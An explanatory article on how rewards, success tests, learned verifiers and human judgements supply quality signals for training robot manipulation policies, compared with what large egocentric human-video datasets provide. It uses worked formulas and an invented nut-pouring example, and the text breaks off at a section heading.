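# Rewards, rubrics, verifiers and human judgement as training data for robots, compared with egocentric video

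## What does it mean to judge the quality of a robot's behaviour?

In robot learning, robots acquire skills from data, whereas older methods had an engineer program each movement. Some of that data shows how to carry out a task. Egocentric video, which a head-worn camera records while a person works, provides large amounts of this data, and one recent model was trained on 20,000 hours of it. Other data records how good a particular attempt was, such as a mark for success, a score out of 100, a person's choice between two attempts or a written reason for that choice. People and models mostly make these judgements by watching video, so the useful comparison is between footage alone and the same footage with a judgement attached. Most of the evidence comes from manipulation, in which robot arms pick up, move and use objects.

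### Copying actions and raising a reward

A policy is the model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes the usual policy as taking in images from one or more cameras, an instruction in words and the state of the robot's joints, and outputting a short run of future actions called an action chunk. Many recent general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA begins as a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text that takes in pictures and answers in words, and is then trained further to produce motor commands. The term VLA dates from Google's RT-2 (2023), which represents robot actions as text tokens so that a VLM can output them.

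Policies learn from two main kinds of recording. A demonstration shows a person doing the task, with their own hands or by steering the robot. A rollout shows one attempt by a policy, successful or not.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is imitation, which adjusts the policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible given what the robot sensed at the time. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, give the training objective in roughly this form:

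$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at time $t$, $c$ is the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of actions that followed. The expression has no term for how good those actions were. If $c$ contains only the instruction, a recording of clumsy behaviour counts as much as one of skilled behaviour.

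Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number given at each step or at the end of an attempt. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Physical Intelligence paper, gives two reasons to train this way. First, errors compound in imitation, because a small slip takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where another slip is more likely. Second, an imitating policy is at best as good as its demonstrations. In the paper's system, each attempt receives an outcome label for whether it achieved the task, and that label sets the reward. A person may also take over partway through and supply the right action, which is called an intervention. According to Kadam and Parsa, fine-tuning on demonstrations is still the default, though reinforcement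 learning on deployed robots has recently become practical at scale.

Reinforcement learning requires someone to provide the reward, while imitation learning needs only recordings, provided someone has already removed the bad ones.

### What footage leaves open

Footage records what happened, but judging whether it was acceptable requires a person, a rule or a model.

Video of a robot often contains the evidence needed to judge its behaviour, but a scoring model can still misjudge it. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a real rollout for the instruction "Pour the nuts from the red cup onto the plate". The robot made steady progress and then spilled nuts outside the plate. Two of the learned scoring models tested in the paper kept raising the reward, frame by frame, through the spill. Both models had footage of the spill but failed to treat it as a reason to lower the score.

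π0.7 shows the same gap from the training side. Ai and colleagues wanted to use failed attempts and mediocre demonstrations as well as good ones. Trained naively on such a mixture, they argue, a policy averages the different ways of acting and performs poorly. So annotators gave episodes a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake. The policy received these labels during training along with the instruction, and at run time an operator can ask for high quality and no mistakes. The added labels made recordings usable that most imitation pipelines would discard.

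### Four attempts at pouring nuts

The possible judgements are easier to compare with an invented example, in which a robot is told to "pour the nuts from the cup onto the plate" and makes four attempts.

- Attempt A: the robot pours cleanly and puts the cup down.
- Attempt B: the robot pours, but spills some of the nuts on the table.
- Attempt C: the robot tilts the cup too little, so nothing comes out, and sets it down.
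- Attempt D: the robot pours cleanly, then knocks the plate off the table.

The four videos look alike for much of their length, as the arm lifts the cup, carries it to the plate and tilts it. C and D are difficult for anything that scores video, because motion and elapsed time usually accompany success, but in these two the nuts are not on the plate at the end. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes both patterns in its tests: motion without its effect, and an achieved condition that the robot later loses.

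### Five things people call quality

The "quality" of a robot's attempt can mean at least five different things. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 scoring methods, lists them separately: task success, progress, execution quality, safety and human preference.

Task success, or outcome, is the plainest of these. A succeeded and C failed. But whether B succeeded depends on how many stray nuts the rule allows, and whether D succeeded depends on when someone checks, because the plate is full at first but ends up on the floor. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 2,300 real-robot episodes from 23 sources, which also defined success differently. Some counted an attempt as successful if it reached the goal, some if it contained no marked anomaly, and some if it passed a threshold on a task-specific score. The timing problem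 also occurs in simulation. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must put an orange on a plate and releases it from too high. The automatic check can register success just before the orange rolls away, so the paper's simulator keeps running for five seconds after the goal is first met.

Progress is how much of the task the robot has achieved at a given moment. It can rise, stall or fall. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a single frame may not be enough to determine progress, because it depends on what happened earlier. For example, the last frame of Attempt C shows a full cup standing on the table and looks much like the first. One could fairly say that the robot ended where it began, or that it completed the lifting and carrying and failed only at the pour.

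Scoring conventions settle such questions differently. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran policies on real robots and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for the *maximum* progress it reached. D would get 100 on that scale, even though the plate fell. Navasardyan and colleagues instead count the fraction of milestones achieved, and a placed object must still be in its place at the end, so D would lose credit for the pour. Both scores include information that a success label leaves out. In Navasardyan and colleagues' collection, 61.2% of the failed attempts had made partial progress.

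Execution quality is how well the robot worked, regardless of whether it finished the task. It covers care, smoothness, efficiency and the absence of damage. Two successful attempts can differ in execution quality, but a success rate counts them the same. Navasardyan and colleagues found that 38.9% of successful attempts involved a harmful event, a retry or both. *Eval-Actions*, a 2026 benchmark, addresses this limitation of success rates with more than 13,000 real-robot episodes for grading how a task went as well as how it ended.

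The policies that succeed most often don't necessarily perform best when they succeed. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) presents a toolkit that turns rollout videos into progress curves and calculates several measures from them, including one for how efficient and steady the successful attempts were. Among 16 policies in simulation, the one with the highest success rate (11.46%) ranked eighth on that measure. The policy that ranked first on it succeeded in only 2.78% of its attempts. This comparison deserves some caution because so low a success rate leaves few successes to grade, those may have been the easy ones, and a learned model produced the progress curves. Still, success rate alone would be a poor guide to how these robots behave when they finish a task.

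Safety covers both harm and the risk of harm. It overlaps with execution quality, since careless movements can break things, but an attempt can be smooth and efficient and still be dangerous. Luo and colleagues count it as a violation if a robot carries a dumbbell too close to a pair of glasses, even if the two never touch. They use the term "unsafe success" for reaching the goal while breaking a safety condition. In one of their tasks, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot simply grabs the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary goal check still records a success.

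Four policies attempted 97 simulated tasks, each designed to have a direct but unsafe route to the goal. With plain instructions, the policies reached the goal in 33.74% of attempts and did so safely in 9.84%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. Because of the task design, these rates don't measure how often robots are dangerous in ordinary kitchens. They do show that many attempts labelled as successes can be unsafe when the obvious route is dangerous.

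A human preference is a judgement that one of two attempts is better, on grounds that can vary. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose their own grounds, and found that evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same progress score yet clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot acted more swiftly or confidently. A preference can therefore combine outcome, progress, care and safety without anyone specifying how much each counts. Two annotators who compared 200 pairs of attempts for Navasardyan and colleagues agreed with each other 88% of the time, but a review of cases where their choices departed from the itemised scores found that they had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events.

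Three of these judgements each put the attempts with the nuts in a different order. In the table below, the success label is based on the scene at the end and allows a few stray nuts. The progress score records the furthest point the robot reached. The preference is that of an imagined person who owns the plate. The attempts and all the values are invented.

| Attempt | Success label | Progress score | Preference |
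|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean pour | success | 100 | 1st |
| B: some nuts spilled | success | 90 | 2nd |
| C: nothing comes out | failure | 60 | 3rd |
| D: clean pour, plate knocked off | failure | 100 | 4th |

A and B get the same label, as do C and D. A and D get the same progress score, and C gets the lowest. The plate's owner ranks D last, because after C the nuts are still in the cup and the robot can try again.

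None of these rankings is wrong, but each would change under a different convention. B would fail under a stricter success rule. If progress were scored on the final state, D's score would drop towards C's. A researcher who only wanted to know whether the robot had learned to pour might well prefer D to C.

### Verifiers and their four uses

Wan and colleagues use the word verifier for anything that supplies such a judgement. In their definition a verifier is a mapping

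$$(\text{context},\ \text{candidate}) \mapsto \text{score}$$

The context is the task, which consists of what the robot observes, the goal and possibly an instruction in words. The candidate is the behaviour being judged, which can be anything from one action chunk to an entire policy. The score may be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution. By this definition, a verifier can be a person with a score sheet, a line of code that compares object positions in a simulator, or a neural network that scores the video, which is called a learned verifier.

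A score is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Liang and colleagues reviewed 114 learned verifiers called reward models and found that their outputs include success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and forecasts of future reward. For attempt C, a success probability of 0.02 and a completion score of 0.6 could both be right. Someone who mistook the completion score for a success probability would conclude that the robot had probably poured the nuts.

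Verifiers have four main uses:

- Choosing training data: engineers keep, discard or reweight recordings according to their scores.
- Ranking attempts or policies: the scores decide which of several attempts was best, or which version of a policy to release.
- Rewarding training: the score serves as the reward that reinforcement learning tries to raise.
- Stopping or correcting a running robot: a low score partway through an attempt blocks the next action or hands control to a person or a stronger policy.

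Some uses tolerate more error than others, but a single error can affect all of them. Suppose a verifier gives attempt D full marks because it scores the pour but not the fall. D then enters the training set as a good example, and the policy that produced it ranks equal to the one that produced A. Reinforcement learning gets no signal to steer the arm away from the plate. At run time, the score stays high even as the plate falls.

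## What can egocentric video teach about quality, and what does it leave out?

Egocentric video now comes in collections of tens or hundreds of thousands of hours, and most of it shows people doing ordinary jobs competently. That makes it attractive for training verifiers as well as policies. But the recordings have no scores, so training a verifier on them requires an assumption, usually that the person succeeded and that later frames are closer to success than earlier ones.

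### What the recordings contain

Besides the video, a recording usually includes a short description of the task and estimates of where the camera and hands were in each frame, often with 21 points per hand. *EgoVerse*, by Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, describes one such collection, which universities and companies built together from 2,087 people doing 1,965 tasks. In the universities' recordings, a person repeats a task, such as putting a cup on a saucer, five to ten times in about five minutes. The companies' recordings cover far more tasks and have a new description every second or two.

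Newer collections are much larger. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained at NVIDIA on footage from homes, shops, workshops and factories. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) releases a corpus drawn mostly from internet video. The data company Lightwheel is publishing EgoSuite-Open100K in two parts, *EgoStandard* and *EgoPro*. Their dataset cards list 90,000 planned hours from a head camera for the first and 10,000 that add wrist cameras for the second. Stephens announced the first 10,000 of these hours in *EgoSuite-Open100K*. NVIDIA has also opened a tenth of the Human-1M corpus, according to O'Shei's (2026) blog post *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

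In November 2026 NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a policy that predicts future images along with actions, in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the figures for its training data. According to NVIDIA, the earlier GR00T N1.7 used EgoScale's footage, so the amount of human video has grown about nineteenfold since then.

| Collection | Hours of human video | Notes |
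|---|---|---|
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | still growing |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | also used about 4 hours of matched robot data |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | 50,000 | 104,289 before filtering |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 100,000 planned | 10,000 in the first release |
| Human-1M | 1,000,000 | 100,000 of them open |
| GR00T 2's training video | about 403,000 | plus 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some footage more than once. *EgoDex* (2025), an 829-hour set with precise hand tracking, contributed to both EgoScale and Open-HumanWAM. Ma and colleagues also kept about 7,000 hours from EgoSuite-Open100K.

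Filming seems to cost much less than preparing the footage for robot training. *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. This is only one estimate, and costs presumably depend a lot on what the buyer asks for. There is demand for such footage. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that recruits gig workers to film themselves and says its customers include three frontier AI labs.

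The filters used to prepare the footage have little to do with how well the person worked. Ma and colleagues kept footage in which the hands were visible, the tracking was steady and the hands kept moving. They cut frames where the estimated position jumped or accelerated too sharply, and discarded chunks in which fewer than 70% of short windows contained enough motion. This removed more than half of the hours. None of these checks concerns the objects, so footage of someone pouring nuts onto the table instead of the plate would still pass. Most of what the filters catch is probably bad tracking, but they may also remove some evidence about execution quality, because a fumble can have the same sudden acceleration as a tracking error and a hesitation can look like idleness.

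### What more hours do for a policy

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of scale by pretraining the same VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then measured how well each version predicted people's wrist and finger movements in 2,000 clips that it had not seen. The mean squared error $L$ followed a simple curve almost exactly:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

$D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. The paper defines it as the number of hours, but with these coefficients the error would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. If $D$ is in thousands, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested, or by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data.

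The versions that predicted better also performed better on robots. After the team trained each version further on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task, the average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. Others have found similar trends. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks rose with every increase in human video up to 7,831 hours, while the robot data stayed fixed. Ma and colleagues found that success in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose with the logarithm of the hours of video. 易 reports that GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the human video grew. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how far the trend extends. It is also unclear how much the trend depends on EgoScale's robot hand, which has 22 movable joints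 and closely resembles a human one.

The best EgoScale policies also needed matched human and robot data. EgoScale recorded people and robots doing 344 tabletop tasks with the same camera arrangement, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. With this added training, a policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Policies that lacked either the large-scale human video or the matched data failed at this task.

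Punamiya and colleagues went further, concluding that additional human data helps only if training includes matched human and robot recordings. That doesn't quite fit with EgoScale, where the rise from 0.30 to 0.71 happened without the matched stage. Scale may explain the difference, since the whole EgoVerse collection is barely larger than the smallest amount of data tested in EgoScale.

None of this required anyone to judge the human footage, which had no quality scores. The error $L$ measures only the distance between a predicted movement and what a person did. A policy that closely imitates competent people will probably pick up some of their care and smoothness, and Zheng and colleagues noticed that policies pretrained on human video moved more smoothly. But they used written scoring rules to measure how well the robots did. In the card-sorting task, lifting several cards at once scored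 0.3, putting the right card in the right holder with a minor disturbance scored 0.9, and a clean placement scored 1.0. In one shirt-folding test, a messy fold lowered the score by 0.1.

### Getting a score from unjudged footage

It is possible to train a verifier on this footage without paying anyone to score it. One approach measures how far the current scene is from a picture of the finished task. VIP, a method that Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2022, does this with a network $\phi$ that turns an image into a list of numbers. It works as follows:

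1. Take a clip of a person doing something and treat its last frame as the goal, $g$.
2. Assume a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with distant steps counting for less.
3. Adjust $\phi$ until the negative distance $-\lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert$ between a frame $o_t$ and the goal behaves like that value.
4. Give the robot a picture of its own finished task as $g$, and reward each step by how much it shortens the distance:

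$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

LIV, a 2023 method from the same group, also trains the network to match images with text, so the goal can be a sentence instead of a picture.

For the nuts, $g$ might be a photograph of a full plate. The distance might not reflect a few nuts on the table beside the plate. Training rewards $\phi$ for capturing whatever helps predict how much of the clip is left, and stray nuts may not help with that if people usually ignore them and carry on.

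The simplest approach uses the clock directly. A frame at time $t$ in a clip of length $T$ gets the label

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

and a network learns to predict that number from the images. The first frame of every clip is near 0 and the last is 1. This gives a progress score for every frame at no annotation cost, but it assumes that the clip ends in success and that the person makes equal progress in every second.

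A third kind of score comes from asking how much the robot's behaviour looks like the behaviour in good recordings. VIPER, which Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues introduced in 2023, first trains a model to predict the next frame of successful videos. The original experiments used recordings of expert agents in simulation, not egocentric video, but the same recipe could use either. The model then stays fixed while the robot practises, and each new frame earns a reward equal to its log probability given the frames before it:

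$$r_t = \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

The full method adds a bonus for exploring. A robot that pours the way the recordings show should get a high score. A good but unusual way of pouring may get a low score. A motionless scene can also be easy to predict, even though the robot achieves nothing.

This approach also depends on the video model correctly predicting what happens to objects. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*. They trained video models on 300 to 30,000 hours of egocentric footage, gave them the first frame, a description and the person's movements, and compared the outlines of hands and objects in the predicted video with the real outlines. More data improved the predictions of both, but accuracy for hands came close to the model's limit, while accuracy for objects improved more slowly and levelled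 off far lower. In one example, the predicted hands are almost exactly in place, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

Supplying the person's movements as a drawn skeleton aligned with the image improved the hands more than adding data did. With the skeleton, 1,000 hours of video gave more accurate hands than 30,000 hours without it. The objects reached a higher level of accuracy only when Dong and colleagues changed the training to put more weight on the objects being handled, and a large gap remained. One likely reason is that ordinary video training penalises errors pixel by pixel, so a large stretch of background counts for more than a few nuts. Predicting an object's motion is harder than seeing where it ended up, so these results don't show that a verifier would misread a finished video. They are more worrying for VIPER, whose scores come from the predictions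 themselves.

### The clock keeps running during a spill

The $t/T$ label leaves out the spill in attempt B's pour. Suppose the attempt takes ten seconds. The last column is an invented example of how a person might score it, lowering the score when nuts spill and raising it again as the rest reach the plate.

| Time | What happens | $t/T$ label | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | the robot lifts the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 |
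| 5 s | the cup is over the plate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 s | nuts start to land on the plate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 s | some nuts land on the table | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 s | the rest land on the plate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 s | the robot puts the cup down | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The label rises by 0.1 in the second when the robot spills the nuts, as it does in every other second. Attempt A, the clean pour, would get the same labels if it took the same time. So would attempt C, in which nothing comes out of the cup, if someone included it in the training set by mistake.

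If training minimises squared error, the best prediction for a frame $o$ is the average label of frames that look like it, $\mathbb{E}[t/T \mid o]$. Nuts on the table tend to appear late in a pouring video, so if the training data includes spills, the network learns to associate them with high scores. If it doesn't, the network may still score a spill highly, because an arm tilting a cup over a plate looks much like the late part of a good attempt. Either could explain the rising scores that Tian and colleagues saw during a real spill, though other training choices could too. The rising score would even pass a common test of learned verifiers, which checks whether scores rise in time order.

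Idle time also changes the label, even though the task is the same. If the robot in Attempt B paused for five seconds after the pour, $T$ would grow to 15 and the label for the frame with the cup over the plate would drop from 0.5 to 0.33. The label would keep rising during the pause, while the robot did nothing.

The label is still useful despite these problems. It separates a cup on the table from a cup over the plate, and the variation in timing partly averages out across thousands of clips. But someone has to know beforehand that the clips show success. This is usually safe to assume for curated human footage, but not for a robot's own attempts, where the aim is to find out whether they succeeded.

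### Adding a robot's failures to human video

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, combined human video with robot attempts that people had marked as successes or failures. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), uses three networks: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts the scene after a chunk of actions, and a value model that scores how promising a scene is. The team pretrained all three on about a million samples of human video. The value model learned to predict

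$$V_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T$$

where $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $r_T$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. In a clip that ends in success, this target depends only on how many steps are left, so it behaves much like $t/T$. Failed attempts are what teach the model that some scenes lead nowhere.

To provide some, a robot spent three hours attempting simple interactions on its own. It collected about 400 episodes, of which 72.8% succeeded, and the team used them to adapt the dynamics and value models. They next trained the policy on 25 demonstrations per task and had it make 20 attempts at each. DGAC then searched the failed attempts for better actions:

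1. For a moment in a failed attempt, it looks for a moment in a successful one with a similar value score and a similar appearance.
2. The policy generates several alternative action chunks, which the successful example steers.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each chunk, and the value model scores those results.
4. The chunk with the highest score becomes the action that the policy learns to take in that situation.

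After a second round, average success on seven real tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for the policy trained only on demonstrations. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but never showed the robot a correction.

The 40% policy had already learned from human video, so the gain doesn't measure what human video adds. Chen and colleagues tested that separately on five of the tasks. Success was 85.3% with all the human video, 60.0% with half and 52.0% with none. Without the three hours of robot practice, success fell to 65.3%, even though the models still learned from the later attempts at each task.

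It's harder to say how much human video improved the judging, because it also improved the robot's starting policy. In the most relevant comparison, the robot succeeded in 61.3% of trials when the policy, dynamics model and value model were all pretrained on robot recordings. Replacing only the dynamics and value models with versions pretrained on human video raised this to 69.3%. With 75 trials in each condition, that is 52 successes instead of 46, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing the policy as well raised the success rate to 85.3%.

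There is better evidence that the adapted models could rank corrections. The researchers put the robot back into 30 situations from failed attempts and had it execute the highest-scoring, middle and lowest-scoring candidates. It recovered 19 times with the highest-scoring candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. The final policy succeeded 85.3% of the time when candidates were chosen with the adapted models, and 64.0% when they were chosen with a general-purpose VLM.

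The system was less reliable at recognising when a task could no longer be completed. In eight failed attempts the scene had changed irreversibly, yet 18% of the frames after the error still passed every check and became training corrections. Attempt D would be a case like this, because no arm movement over the table can put nuts on a plate that is on the floor. Such frames made up about 7% of all corrections, so the policy still improved.

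### What the footage lacks

Failures are rare in human video because people are good at everyday tasks, and those who film for robot companies are trying to do them properly. The mistakes they do make differ from a robot's. Robots often make errors such as closing a hand three centimetres to the left of a cup and then carrying on as if holding it, which people seldom do. Chen and colleagues gave the scarcity of robot failures in human video as a reason for the three hours of practice. How much failure data a verifier needs is an empirical question, but current egocentric collections can't supply much.

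Comparisons between attempts are also missing, although the footage needed to make them exists. In EgoVerse, people repeat the same task several times within minutes, and Punamiya and colleagues noticed consistent differences between demonstrators in timing, coordination and hand movement. Some of those repetitions must be better than others, but the collection's annotations record only what happened, not which attempt was better. An annotator could watch two repetitions and choose the better one, which would probably cost far less than filming new ones.

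Cameras don't record force or touch. A video of someone tightening a jar lid shows the hand turning but not how hard it turns. O'Shei notes that Human-1M's hand tracking gives positions but no joint torques or tactile feedback. Some projects are trying to address this, including Being-H0.8, which Ma and colleagues cite for modelling vision and touch together.

Egocentric video also leaves out the robot's body, and what counts as good movement depends on that body. Ma and colleagues reduce each human hand to a wrist position, an orientation and one number for how open the grip is, because a two-fingered gripper can do little more than that. A person can steady a cup with the little finger while pouring, and a robot that copies the wrist movement without the finger may spill. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movement alone, their robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its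 hand too early. A verifier trained only on video of people might score such an attempt highly until the tool slipped.

Finally, footage doesn't include a standard for what is acceptable. If a hundred clips show people spilling a few nuts and moving on, that is decent evidence that people tolerate such spills at home, but it may be a poor standard for a hospital kitchen or for someone with an allergy. A caption such as "pours nuts onto plate" doesn't help, since it fits all of these cases. The owner of the kitchen has to set the limit, because it can't be learned from more footage of other people's kitchens.

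### Is the real problem that cameras can't see forces?

One could object that this puts too much weight on missing judgements, and that verifiers make mistakes because manipulation depends mostly on contact, which video doesn't show. Two attempts to plug in a connector can look identical even though one bent a pin. If that is right, no amount of video annotation would fix the problem, and the money should go on force and touch sensors.

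A little mathematics helps to separate the two possibilities. Let $q$ be the true quality of an attempt, which someone could establish by inspecting the result closely, let $v$ be the video, and let $f(v)$ be the score from a verifier that sees only the video. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - f(v))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid v)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[q \mid v] - f(v))^2\big]$$

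A verifier that judges quality from video has two sources of error. First, attempts that look the same on video can differ in true quality, and only another sensor or a better camera angle can reduce this error. Second, the verifier falls short of the best possible judgement from the video, and better training could close that gap.

Human judgement can help estimate how much of a verifier's error comes from information missing from the video. If people watching only the video can judge the attempts accurately, that share must be small, and most of the error is the verifier's own. This seems to be the case for many known mistakes. In Tian and colleagues' example, the nuts that fell outside the plate are plainly visible. In Chen and colleagues' study, two annotators sorted 37 failed attempts by whether the robot could still recover, settling disagreements by discussion. They identified eight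 unrecoverable attempts, which the automatic checks only partly caught. The annotators knew how each attempt turned out, so the comparison wasn't equal, but it does suggest that the needed information was available without a force sensor.

But people who judge from video can only report the failures they can see, so a benchmark built from their judgements will make hidden damage look rarer than it is. Perfect agreement between two annotators wouldn't solve this, because both would pass the bent pin. A fair test would have people score the videos first, then compare their scores with force readings or an inspection of the objects.

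Video should usually be enough to judge pouring, folding, sorting and tidying if the camera has a clear view, and wrist cameras help when a hand blocks the head camera. For plugging in connectors, tightening lids or handling soft fruit, measured force may be a more useful reward than any number of opinions about the footage.

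## When can a rule, a simulator or a sensor supply the reward?

For some tasks, a person can write a rule for what is acceptable, which footage doesn't contain, and have a program apply it. The program needs facts such as where the plate is or how hard the gripper is pressing. A simulator provides these facts exactly, while a real robot gets some of them from its sensors and has to estimate the rest.

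### Success tests in simulation

A success predicate is a true-or-false test on the state of a simulated scene. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, builds its tests from small parts such as On(A, B), In(A, B) and Open(X). For the instruction to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, the test would be roughly

$$g(s) = \text{Open}(\text{drawer}) \wedge \text{In}(\text{bowl}, \text{drawer})$$

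where $s$ is the state of the scene and $g$ is 1 if both parts are true and 0 otherwise. The simulation stops as soon as $g$ becomes 1. The instructions follow templates from Ego4D, a large collection of egocentric video with written descriptions. Human video therefore suggested what the robot should do, but the researchers had to add the tests.

Such tests use almost no resources, so they can also select training data. Wan and colleagues describe MimicGen, which adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new object positions, runs the results in simulation and keeps only the attempts that pass.

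The four attempts at pouring nuts show how much the reward depends on the wording and timing of the test. Suppose the cup holds 20 nuts and the test requires at least 15 on the plate. In attempt B, three nuts land on the table. In attempt D, all the nuts end up on the floor with the plate.

| Attempt | Stop when the test first passes | Test at the end | Test at the end, with no nuts allowed on the table |
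|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean pour | pass | pass | pass |
| B: some nuts spilled | pass | pass | fail |
| C: nothing comes out | fail | fail | fail |
| D: clean pour, plate knocked off | pass | fail | fail |

LIBERO's stopping rule would end D before the plate fell, so even the recording would leave out the accident. It would also end A before the robot put the cup down, so training would not reward a policy for learning that step. Testing at the end catches D's accident but still misses B's spill, because the rule only counts nuts on the plate. The stricter rule catches the spill but gives B the same score as C, although most of B's nuts reached the plate.

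### Training a policy on a single bit

One bit per attempt can be enough to improve a policy a lot. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations and then trains it as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting scene, choosing its actions partly at random so that the attempts differ.
2. The simulator's success test gives attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
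3. The training algorithm compares each reward with those of the other attempts in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. It makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the actions in the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action gets the score of its attempt, so clumsy movements in a successful attempt are rewarded too. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing, so the method discards such groups and draws new ones. It also samples actions more randomly than usual and lets each update raise the probability of an unlikely action slightly further. On LIBERO's longest tasks, each of these three changes added 10 to 15 percentage points to the success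 rate.

The table gives average success rates before and after this training. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulator for two-armed robots.

| Test | Demonstrations per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | 50 | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | 1 | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks | 0 | 0% | 0% |
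| Real robot, four tasks | 1,000, all simulated | 17.5% | 38.5% |

On LIBERO, the policy did better with one demonstration per task and a binary success reward than with fifty demonstrations and no reward. But a policy that never succeeds can't learn from this reward, because there is no success to reinforce. The demonstrations get the policy to the point where some attempts succeed.

The bit also doesn't specify how the robot should do the task. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasped, lifted and placed the can, but the trained policy learned to push it across the table. Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut" and treat it as a discovery, which seems fair for a closed can. Pushing an open cup of nuts might spill them, but a test of the cup's final position would score pushing and carrying the same.

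### Moving the test to a real robot

The policy behind the real-robot result in the table trained entirely in simulation, so it didn't require a success test in the real world. People only measured the outcome. Training in simulation is a good option if someone can simulate the task well enough.

Training on the real robot is harder because the test depends on where objects are, which a camera system can only estimate. Small errors matter near the threshold. Suppose an orange must be within 10 cm of the centre of a plate, and the position estimate has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 2 cm. An orange that is actually at 9 cm would then fail the test about 31% of the time. Counting nuts is even harder, because they are small and hide one another.

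A person can supply the bit instead. In Amin and colleagues' system, a fixed formula turns the outcome label into a reward at each step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The total reward for a success is then minus the number of steps before the last one, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one. SimpleVLA-RL rewards quick and slow successes equally. Another substitute is a classifier trained on human-labelled examples. ConRFT, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, uses one for training on real robots. The reward then comes from a learned verifier, so the verifier's errors become errors in the reward.

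### Scoring how far an attempt was from breaking a rule

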